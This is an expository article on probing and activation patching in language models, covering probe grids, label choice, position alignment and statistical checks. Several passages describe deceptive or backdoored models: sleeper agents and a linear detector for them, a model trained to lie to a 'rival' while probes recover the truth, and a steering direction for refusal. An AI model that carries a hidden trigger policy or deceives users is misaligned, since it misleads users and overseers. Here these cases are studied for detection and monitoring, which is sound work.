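# Probing and patching across token positions: finding when a language model can use a piece of information

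## What it means for information to become usable at a token

Probing and patching are two methods for studying the internal states of language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a chosen fact from those states. Patching replaces one state with another during a run and measures whether the output changes. Researchers use both to find out when a model can use a piece of information, such as the value of a variable in an arithmetic problem or the word that will end a line of verse. The two methods can point to different places in the same text. To see why, it helps to know how a model stores what it has read and which parts of that store its later steps can reach.

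### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A token's position is its place in this sequence, and the numbering continues from the user's prompt into the model's output.

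Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer updates it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to one another by reading from it and adding to it.

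Write $h_{i,\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step (normalisation), each layer performs two additions, which appear in slightly different notation in a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026):

$$h'_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{1,\ell-1}, \ldots, h_{i,\ell-1})$$

$$h_{i,\ell} = h'_{i,\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{i,\ell})$$

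Attn stands for attention. An attention head at position $i$ gives a weight to every position up to and including $i$, takes content from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately, so attention is the only part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. The state at a late layer can therefore still contain information that an early layer wrote, even after that information has served its purpose.

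### Two clocks: position and layer

The state $h_{i,\ell}$ can affect only layers above $\ell$, at position $i$ and, through attention, at later positions. It cannot affect earlier positions because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. In a 32-layer model, a result that first appears after layer 20 at the ninth token is available to layers 21 to 32 at that token and every later one, but layers 1 to 20 at the tenth token run without it. Saying when a model has some information therefore requires both a token position and a layer.

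In a standard transformer, information from higher layers can get back to lower layers only through the token that the model writes, which becomes the input at the next position and passes through every layer. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes everything else as "depth-frozen", meaning that it persists but only higher layers can read it. The written token carries very little by comparison, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, according to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026). Both papers report training models of up to a billion parameters that feed a richer state back to the bottom layer along with the token, which removes this restriction on what lower layers can read at later tokens.

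Whether a model answers correctly can depend on the layer at which information becomes usable. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. They decoded the hidden states by having the model itself put them into words. The state at "Imagine" tended to encode the intermediate answer in early layers, and the state at the last token encoded the final answer only in later layers. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Four of the six models showed a delay when they failed, though in one it was very slight.

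The team then copied the hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the model more layers to process it. For up to 66% of the failed queries, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This is a lenient measure, since a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. Still, it suggests that on many of these queries the model computed the intermediate answer at an early enough token but in too late a layer.

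### Probes, patching and steering

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a method in which researchers run a model on many inputs, save its internal representations, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. A linear probe bases its prediction only on a weighted sum of the representation vector's entries. If it predicts the property better than suitable baselines do, the property is decodable at the position and layer the representations came from.

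In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run of the model (the recipient run) with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input (the donor run), then checks whether the output shifts towards the donor's.

Steering is also an intervention, but the experimenter chooses a vector and adds it to an activation during a run. Barez and colleagues mention a single direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards or away from refusing a request.

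### Readable, read and relied upon

Suppose that a probe at some position recovers the value of a variable with high accuracy. It is tempting to conclude that the model "has" the value there and acts on it, but this runs together three separate claims:

- The variable is **readable**: an outside classifier can recover it from the state at that position.
- The variable is **read**: later computation in the model takes it from that position.
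- The variable is **relied upon**, or causally used: the behaviour under study depends on that reading, so that changing the value there changes what the model does.

The probe's accuracy is evidence that the variable is readable, but it does not settle the other two claims. Philosophers have made a similar distinction. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a component of a model represents a property, two of which are relevant here. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) states them, the information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property, and the use criterion requires the system to use this information to perform its task. The use criterion covers both reading and reliance, which are worth separating because a model can read a state without the behaviour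 of interest depending on it.

An experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) shows how that happens. The researchers took pairs of prompts for a rhyming poem that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. They patched the state at the line break after that word from one prompt (the donor) into the other and let the model write the fourth line. The new line began with the donor's version of the opening word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch, but the rhyme six words later did not change. The model therefore used the state at the line break to choose the opening word, at least sometimes, but not to choose the rhyme.

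Information can also be readable in the state from which the model produces a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

Conversely, a model can sometimes be steered even when probes fail to find the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which added vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to find the answer. Whether information counts as readable depends on which classifiers have been tried, so a failed probe does not show that the model isn't using the state.

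### The earliest position at which a variable could be known

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model determines all the activations that follow, so hidden states cannot contain information that the input lacks. The form of that information, and which parts of the model can access it, can still change across layers and token positions. Because a causal model processes the input from left to right, the activations at a given position cannot use information that appears only in later tokens.

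The prompt "A=1+B, B=2; A=?" shows the limit clearly. It comes from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), a study of arithmetic reasoning by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues. The prompt has thirteen positions if every letter, digit and sign is one token and we ignore the spaces.

| Position | Text so far | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A=1+B | open | open (one more than B) |
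| 8 | A=1+B, B= | open | open (one more than B) |
| 9 | A=1+B, B=2 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 2 | 3 |

Both variables have the same earliest possible position, the token "2". No state before it can settle either value.

A and B become usable at different layers. At position 9 the token is the value of B, so a probe can read it at the bottom of the stack, before the model has computed anything. For A, attention has to fetch the "1" and the "+" from earlier positions, and some layer has to compute the sum. Kudo and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Their probes for B passed the study's threshold of 90% accuracy at the equation "B=2", the earliest possible position. For A, the best probe anywhere in the prompt reached only 35.8%. Accuracy for A passed 90% only in the reasoning the model wrote afterwards, at the equation that states the answer, so a value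 may become usable long after the earliest position where the model could have computed it.

The bound also provides a check on an experiment. If a probe beats chance at tokens before the bound, it has found some regularity in the test material. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek sentences, probes for sentence type passed this check. They stayed at chance at every layer until the words that settle the type appeared, then rose above chance from the early layers onward.

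Working out the bound takes care because the rules for generating test items can determine a value before it appears in the prompt. Kudo and colleagues restrict all values to a single digit, so a problem that opens with "A=9+B" already fixes B at 0 and A at 9, four tokens before B's value appears.

The value of B can be present at almost any position after position 9. Attention may carry it to the semicolon or the question mark, and it stays there unless a layer removes it. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information that downstream computation never accesses. Suppose the state at the semicolon contains a perfect copy of B, but the attention heads that help produce the answer read B from position 9. A probe will recover B at both positions, but overwriting the copy at the semicolon will leave the answer at 3.

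The model's architecture prevents it from using some copies of B. Later positions cannot attend to the output of the top layer. At a token inside the prompt, that output is used only to predict the next token, which the prompt already contains. The model therefore never uses the copy of B in that output, even if a probe can recover it without error.

The model may also use a copy for something other than what the experimenter has in mind. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility for states that contain information about later text. Such information can look like a sign of planning when the model uses it only to predict the next token.

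### What a monitor needs and what an intervention needs

How much these distinctions matter depends on the task. A monitor, a program that watches a model's internal states for signs of trouble, can work with information that is merely readable. Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful hidden policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for them from the difference between two sets of activations. The prompts used to produce these activations could be as generic as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. They included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The detector still separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Such a detector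 can serve as an alarm whether or not the model itself uses the direction that the detector reads.

When a probe is used as a monitor, its reading needs to track whatever the monitor is meant to detect. On the error trials in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the model answered incorrectly, so whenever the probe identified the correct answer, its reading would have been a wrong prediction of the model's answer.

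Being able to read a variable from a model's states is not enough to explain or change the model's behaviour. Millière writes that probing alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. Showing that the model does use it requires intervening on its states. To make the model answer the arithmetic prompt as if B were 5, an engineer has to find the copy of B that later layers read and edit it at a layer early enough for the remaining layers to act on the change. Even then, the edit may fail on other inputs. Barez and colleagues caution that the computation an experimenter has found may be only one of several that produce the behaviour together, and that an intervention that works in one setting may not work in another.

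## Training a probe at every token position and layer

A probe grid is a table of probe accuracies with one cell for every token position and layer tested. A researcher trains a separate linear probe for each cell, always for the same variable, on states from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. The grid shows where the variable is decodable and how early in the text it can first be decoded. Its reliability depends largely on how the researcher, before training, chooses the label and matches positions across prompts of different lengths.

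### Choosing the variable and its labels

The first step is to choose a behaviour, such as answering a multiple-choice question, and a variable that might drive it. If the question has a right answer, the probe can be trained to predict either the correct answer or the answer the model gave. Probes for the correct answer test whether the model's states contain the solution. The model's own answer is the better label for finding out when the model settled on an answer, because it can settle on a wrong one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used the model's final choice among four options as the label, to find out how early in a long chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer) a probe could predict that choice.

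The two labels are identical on every question the model gets right, so a probe trained only on those questions could be tracking either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model must report the bit truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only the ally trials.

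This probe, trained only on ally trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and a value near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The true bit and the answer the rules prescribe are the same number on ally trials, so the first probe's training data could not separate them. They are opposites on rival trials, where a probe that tracks the prescribed answer has to score close to zero as a detector of truth. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

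A dataset needs questions the model gets wrong to show whether a probe predicts the correct answer or the model's answer, because the two labels are identical on every other question. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a set of 1,000 contains about 100 that can show the difference. A probe might also predict the letter the model writes. Jayabahu redrew the two answer letters and their meanings on every trial, so that a probe could not find the answer by predicting a letter.

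Labels can also be imbalanced. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labeled each state from the model's chain of thought by whether copying it into a run without a chain of thought recovered the right answer. On average this worked for only 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. The paper reports AUROC instead of accuracy, and such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

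### Making positions correspond across prompts

Each cell of the grid combines one state from every prompt, so position 12 must have the same role in all of them. The simplest way to ensure this is to use a fixed template whose variable words all have the same number of tokens.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained probes at every token position and layer in *Fresh in Memory*, a study of whether a model's states reveal when it learned something. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about six groups of people, one group after another, and replaced every name with a made-up string of three tokens. The test questions followed one template, so the name occupied the same positions in each. Probes distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, but they could not do so until after the first tokens of the name. Accuracy was highest at the end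 of the name and at the last token of the question, mostly in the upper half of the model's 16 layers.

Real names vary in token count. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) lists "Einstein" as one token and "Emily Dickinson" as two for the model Qwen3-8B-Base. If the name comes early in the prompt, every later word is one position further along in the Dickinson version. A probe for position 12 would then be trained on the twelfth token of the Einstein prompt and, from the Dickinson prompt, the token that comes eleventh in the Einstein version. Positions can also shift between models, because tokenisers can split the same text differently. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the example of "1989", which may be a single token in one tokeniser and "198" and "9" in another.

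One way to align token positions across prompts is to discard prompts whose token lengths differ. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, kept only sets of prompts in which both the names and the whole prompts had identical token lengths, which left 168 sets. This makes the sample smaller and restricts it to names that the tokeniser splits into the same number of tokens.

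The alternative is to count from a landmark, a token with the same role in every prompt. If the landmark is at position $m_i$ in prompt $i$, the grid's columns become offsets from $m_i$, and column 0 holds the landmark. *Slot Machines* (2026), in which each prompt described eight characters in four sentences each, took states from the full stops after preliminary tests suggested that these carried the characters' traits more robustly than random tokens did. In the Greek sentences of *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, the word that opens the relative clause is a natural landmark. That paper averaged the token vectors of words with several tokens, which keeps words aligned but hides any change within a word.

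Counting back from the end of the prompt can land on different kinds of tokens in different models. Jayabahu points out that the markers opening the assistant's turn take several tokens in Llama's chat format and fewer in Gemma's, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each. Formatting can also matter within one model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes scored 20.6–28.9% on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and shifted every position after them, so the drop could come from the format, the positions or both.

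### Aligning answers of different lengths

Templates don't help when the model writes freely, because one response may begin with "Hartford" and another may reach it after two sentences. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) therefore locates the exact answer tokens, which it defines as the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

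To find the answer in a response automatically, Orgad and colleagues first searched for the known correct answer. If that failed, they asked a language model to extract the short answer, allowing up to five attempts to produce text that appeared word for word in the response. They dropped the question if every attempt failed. In a trial on 1,000 responses to trivia questions, each of four models successfully extracted the answers from its own output 95–99% of the time.

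Their probes predicted whether the model's answer was right. The table gives the probes' AUROC at different tokens, on trivia questions and mathematics problems.

| Token probed | Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | Llama3-8b-instruct, trivia | Llama3-8b-instruct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
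| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The choice of token made a large difference in mathematics and almost none for Llama on trivia. Across the full grid for Mistral, the signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened during the response, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again slightly near the end. A study that probed only the last token would have underestimated what the states contain. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to the question, marking words such as "South Carolina" and "capital" as its exact tokens.

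This alignment suits a study of errors better than a search for the first sign of an answer. Researchers can identify the answer token only once the response is finished, and the answer is already determined by the time the model writes that token.

Long chains of thought may have no single landmark. Boppana and colleagues divided them into bins of 5% of their length and averaged over questions within each bin. In a 4,000-token text, each bin covers 200 tokens, so this gives only a rough position. If the reasoning has numbered steps, they are finer landmarks. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used the state just before each "Step" marker, although the number of steps also varied, with a median of four in one version of the model and six in another.

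Under any of these schemes, a probe can end up relying on text length. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can partly recover how far through its reasoning a model is, though less well in long texts. If wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, a probe for correctness at token 500 could beat chance just by detecting progress, because a short text is nearly finished by then and a long one has barely begun. Comparing texts at the same fraction of their length removes this particular cue, but the fraction is unknown until the model stops writing, so a live monitor cannot use it.

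### Saving states, fitting probes and splitting the data

Once the positions are aligned, the researcher runs the model and saves the vector at every token position and layer. For 2,000 prompts of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this means 3.2 million vectors, or about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Recording exactly where in the layer each vector came from helps avoid confusion. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), "layer 15" refers to the residual stream entering that layer, but in another study it might mean the stream leaving it. Saving everything in one run is also safer, because *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* found that running the same input again in a separate process did not always reproduce the stored activations within the study's tolerance.

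For a variable with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression. Let $h^{(i)}_{t,\ell}$ be the state for prompt $i$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The probe for that cell estimates the probability of the first value as

$$p_i = \sigma\left(w_{t,\ell}^{\top} h^{(i)}_{t,\ell} + b_{t,\ell}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w_{t,\ell}$ and the constant $b_{t,\ell}$ so that the probabilities match the labels, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, which is a serious risk here. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs and fewer training examples than that can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training data shows nothing.

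Accuracy on held-out data is informative only if the test examples are not too similar to the training examples. States from one chain of thought resemble one another, so a probe trained on some of them can succeed on the rest by recognising the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore divides the questions, rather than the states, into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. Krasheninnikov and colleagues train on 80% of the people in their data and test on the other 20%. For a grammar task, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) groups sentences by the words before the verb, so that no such opening appears in both the training and test sets.

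The damage from a careless split varies. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), ignoring the groups changed results by at most two percentage points. But only comparing results with and without grouping can show that the leak was small, and grouping takes almost no extra work.

If the test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, the probe's score may also depend on the templates' wording. In a variant of the game where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, Jayabahu trained a probe on two of four templates and tested it on the other two. From layer 28 onward its AUROC was 0.93–0.98, so most of the signal carried over. Repeating the procedure with new prompts shows how much the scores depend on the sample. *Shifting Mechanisms* did this eight times, drawing 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts each time.

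### Turning the grid into an onset position

The onset position is the first position at which the best probe over layers passes a threshold $\tau$ fixed in advance:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{acc}(t,\ell) > \tau\,\}$$

Kudo and colleagues used this rule in their arithmetic study.

The grid below is invented. It uses the prompt "A=1+B, B=2; A=?", with both digits drawn at random for each prompt. The probes predict whether A is odd or even, so guessing gives 50%. Position 9, which holds the value of B, is again the earliest possible onset. The grid shows accuracy in per cent for four of the model's 32 layers.

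| Layer | 8: "=" | 9: "2" | 10: ";" | 11: "A" | 12: "=" | 13: "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50 | 68 | 74 | 64 | 81 | 96 |
| 24 | 52 | 72 | 69 | 61 | 84 | 93 |
| 16 | 49 | 63 | 58 | 55 | 66 | 71 |
| 8 | 51 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| **Best** | **52** | **72** | **74** | **64** | **84** | **96** |

With a threshold of 70%, the onset is position 9, the earliest possible. It moves to position 10 at 73%, 12 at 80%, and 13 at 90%. A researcher who chose the threshold after looking at the grid could report that the model computes the parity immediately or only at the end of the question. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, and reporting $t^*$ for several thresholds shows how much the onset depends on that choice. A suitable threshold also depends on how many values the variable can take, since 60% accuracy is close to chance for two equally common values but far above it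 for ten.

The onset at 73% depends on a single cell, the top layer at the semicolon, where the model cannot use a copy of the variable. Leaving the top layer out of the maximum at every position before the last avoids counting such unusable copies. The best accuracy can also fall back below the threshold, as it does at position 11, where it drops to 64%. A stricter rule defines the onset as the first position from which the best accuracy stays above the threshold to the end. With a 70% threshold, this moves the onset from position 9 to position 12.

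Sampling error also makes the onset $t^*$ uncertain. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about three points, so accuracy at position 9 could easily fall below 70% in a second sample, which would make the onset later. Resampling the test items many times and recomputing $t^*$ each time gives a range of plausible onsets.

### The best of many cells

A grid of 50 positions and 32 layers has 1,600 cells. Suppose that no cell contains information about a variable with two equally common values, and that the test set has 200 items. The number of items each probe gets right is then like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. This corresponds to an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

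For one cell chosen in advance, 124 correct answers out of 200 would be impressive, because guessing does so well less than once in 2,000 attempts. With 1,600 independent cells, however, there are 1,600 attempts. The chance that the best cell gets at least $c$ items right is

$$1 - \left(1 - P(X \ge c)\right)^{1600}$$

where $X$ is the number correct by guessing in one cell. For $c = 124$ this comes to about one half. The best cell in an empty grid therefore scores around 62%, and nine times out of ten it lands between 60.5% and 64%.

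The onset rule has the same problem. If the threshold is 60%, a grid of this size with no signal has about a 95% chance of containing at least one cell above it. The first false crossing is more likely than not to fall within the first 12 positions, where it would look like an early onset. A threshold of 90% avoids these false crossings, but it will date weak signals late or miss them.

The solution is to choose the cell on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. Orgad and colleagues used validation data to select the layer for each token, then measured performance on the test set. A cell that reached 62% by luck would fall to about 50% on new items. To find an onset, the researcher can pick the best layer at each position on validation data and apply the threshold to test data. This avoids searching over layers in the test data, but the researcher still searches over positions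 there, so a third set is useful for confirming the position found.

Cells in a real grid are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the contents of the residual stream. A grid of 1,600 cells may therefore behave like one with far fewer, and the best of 100 independent cells would average about 59% by chance. To get the right comparison for a particular grid, the researcher shuffles the labels once for the whole grid, refits every probe and records the best score, then repeats this several hundred times. A real result should beat nearly all of those best scores. Another option is to look for runs of neighbouring cells. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* tests for unbroken ranges of layers above or below chance, which a single lucky probe is unlikely to produce.

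### One probe for each position or one for all

A researcher can train one probe per layer on states from all positions together, instead of a separate probe for every position. The shared probe has more training data and works at positions missing from that data, which makes it practical for long outputs. But it can only find information stored in much the same form at every position. If a variable's form changes from one token to the next, separate probes can still find it.

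*How Much is Left?* (2026) uses the same probe at every token of the output to predict how many tokens remain. Probes trained on ordinary language beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while probes trained on artificial tasks such as counting did so in 2 of 28. A shared probe may therefore work across token positions and still fail on another kind of text.

The choice between shared and separate probes can change an estimate of timing without changing accuracy much. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two in models that fill in a whole text over repeated steps, so its probes cover steps instead of token positions. At the final step, the shared probe identified parts of speech with 60.2% accuracy and exact tokens with 15.5%, compared with 58.6% and 14.6% for separate probes. But token accuracy peaked at step 16 with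 the shared probe and at step 0 with separate ones.

Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance across layers and positions when predicting the model's final answer from its reasoning. They succeeded with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the text so far and combine the tokens' states using those weights. With these probes, the onset marks the point by which the text so far contains enough to predict the answer, and the information may sit in tokens well before that point. By contrast, Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, got the best results from single tokens, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 for predicting whether a program was correct. The results may differ because Klassert probed selected fixed positions, whereas Boppana and colleagues needed a prediction at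 arbitrary points in a long text.

Fitting a new probe in every cell also makes the cells harder to compare, because a change in score can come from the probe instead of the states. Jayabahu found a large effect of this kind across 14 versions of an instruction given to Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true bit on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference version and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

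A frozen probe can also give misleading results. Probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit dropped as low as 0.282 on a task where the model had to infer it, but refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

### Training at one position and testing at the others

The temporal generalisation matrix extends this comparison to every pair of positions. For a given layer, the entry $G(t,t')$ is the accuracy of a probe trained at position $t$ and tested at position $t'$. The diagonal, where $t=t'$, is one row of the probe grid. The other entries show whether the model stores the variable in a similar form at different positions.

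King and Dehaene proposed the method in 2014 for brain recordings, using moments in time instead of token positions. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a study of brain activity during language production, explains the two basic patterns. A stable code produces a square of high accuracy, because a probe trained at any moment works at all the others. A code that keeps changing produces a diagonal band. Accuracy along the diagonal can be equally high in both cases, so the ordinary grid cannot distinguish the two codes. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* measured the difference by comparing how long each probe kept working with how long the information was decodable.

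Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, brought the method to language models before transformers had become standard. Their model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM reads one word at a time and passes a hidden state and a memory cell on to the next step. It has no attention to look back at earlier words, so these two vectors have to carry any information it will use later through every word in between.

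The team probed for grammatical number. In "The key to the cabinets over there is", the verb has to agree with "key", despite the plural "cabinets" in between. They first trained one probe for each component of the model, using states from all the words together. Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower between them. Yet the model often chose the right verb, so it must have kept the number, and the team suspected that it stored the number in a different form between the subject and the verb.

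Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe at each position and tested every probe at every position. Their sentences had the subject at position 0, a distracting noun at position 3 and the verb at position 6. When the model chose the right verb, probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions, and probes trained elsewhere worked poorly at those two. Probes trained at positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well throughout that range, and the probe from position 4 generalised best. They concluded that the model used at least two codes, a short-lived one around the subject and a more lasting one for carrying the subject's grammatical number forward.

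When the model chose the wrong verb, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject, before the distracting noun appeared. It fell below chance at positions 4 and 5, after that noun. Because there are only two possible values, below-chance accuracy means that the probes tended to predict the opposite number, as they would if the state had taken on the number of the distracting noun. The paper instead interprets the drop as a loss of information.

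Because of the weakness at the subject, the team intervened there by pausing the model, applying the probes to its hidden state and memory cell, and nudging both vectors to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct grammatical number. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The effect on the probes persisted through later words and sometimes grew stronger.

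This is evidence that the model used the information the probes had found, though the numbers are modest. With the nudge, the model got 35 of the 41 natural sentences right, up from 32. The 369 nonsense sentences give firmer support, with a rise from 261 to 279 correct. Because the nudge used the right answer for each sentence, it tests what the model relies on but could not correct the model when the right answer is unknown.

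In a transformer, attention can retrieve the subject's number directly from the subject's position when the model reaches the verb, so the representations of the words in between need not contain it. If a probe trained at the subject fails at a later word, the number may be encoded there in a different form or may be absent. The diagonal of the matrix, where each probe is tested at the position it was trained on, helps to distinguish these cases, because a probe trained at the later word should succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

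Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used part of this design in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions with no conversation before them, then tested it after each turn of a conversation. This corresponds to one row of the matrix, with turns in place of tokens. In Gemma 3 27B, after a conversation in which the model had discussed its own consciousness, the probe still classified answers to basic science questions correctly. For questions about the conversation's topic, its scores reversed, so that it scored false answers as true. Since the probe still worked on the science questions, the change seems specific to the topic rather than a change in how the model represents truth overall.

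In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on prompt tokens and tested on response tokens scored 50% (chance) at layer 20 and 87.3% at layer 35. Transfer between positions can therefore depend heavily on the layer. The comparison also switched from deception the prompt had asked for to spontaneous deception, so position alone may not explain the poor result at layer 20.

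Researchers have also trained probes at some layers and tested them at others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a model's preferences transferred well between layers from about layer 26 upward, but poorly between the early and late halves of the network. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, a word-order probe trained on layers 20–31 did worse than chance on earlier layers, classifying 99.3% of the sentences with unusual word order as having the usual one. The probe used four summary statistics of the states instead of the states themselves, and the weights on those statistics changed sign around layer 22. Probes fitted within the early layers could still tell the two word orders apart, so the transfer failed because the early and late layers encode word order differently, not because the information was missing.

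## Checking what a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can score well at a position even if the model does not use the variable there. The probe may have memorised the task from its training examples, or it may be reading a different feature that correlates with the variable, such as the identity of the current word. Attention may have copied the information from an earlier token even though no later computation uses the copy. The researcher may also have collected the data in a way that reveals the answer. Each of these problems has its own check, and passing the checks is good evidence that the state contains information about the variable, but does not show whether the model uses it.

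### Control tasks and selectivity

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word in a sentence a tag such as noun or verb. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can recognise the word can memorise its tag and score well, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might be tag 17 in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

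One study probed ELMo, an early language model with two LSTM layers, using 45 part-of-speech tags. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on real tags, though slightly higher, is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, and the probe still scored 97.2% on real tags.

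Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain the slightly higher accuracy there. The same reversal could occur between positions in a probe grid if the word is easier to identify at one position than at another.

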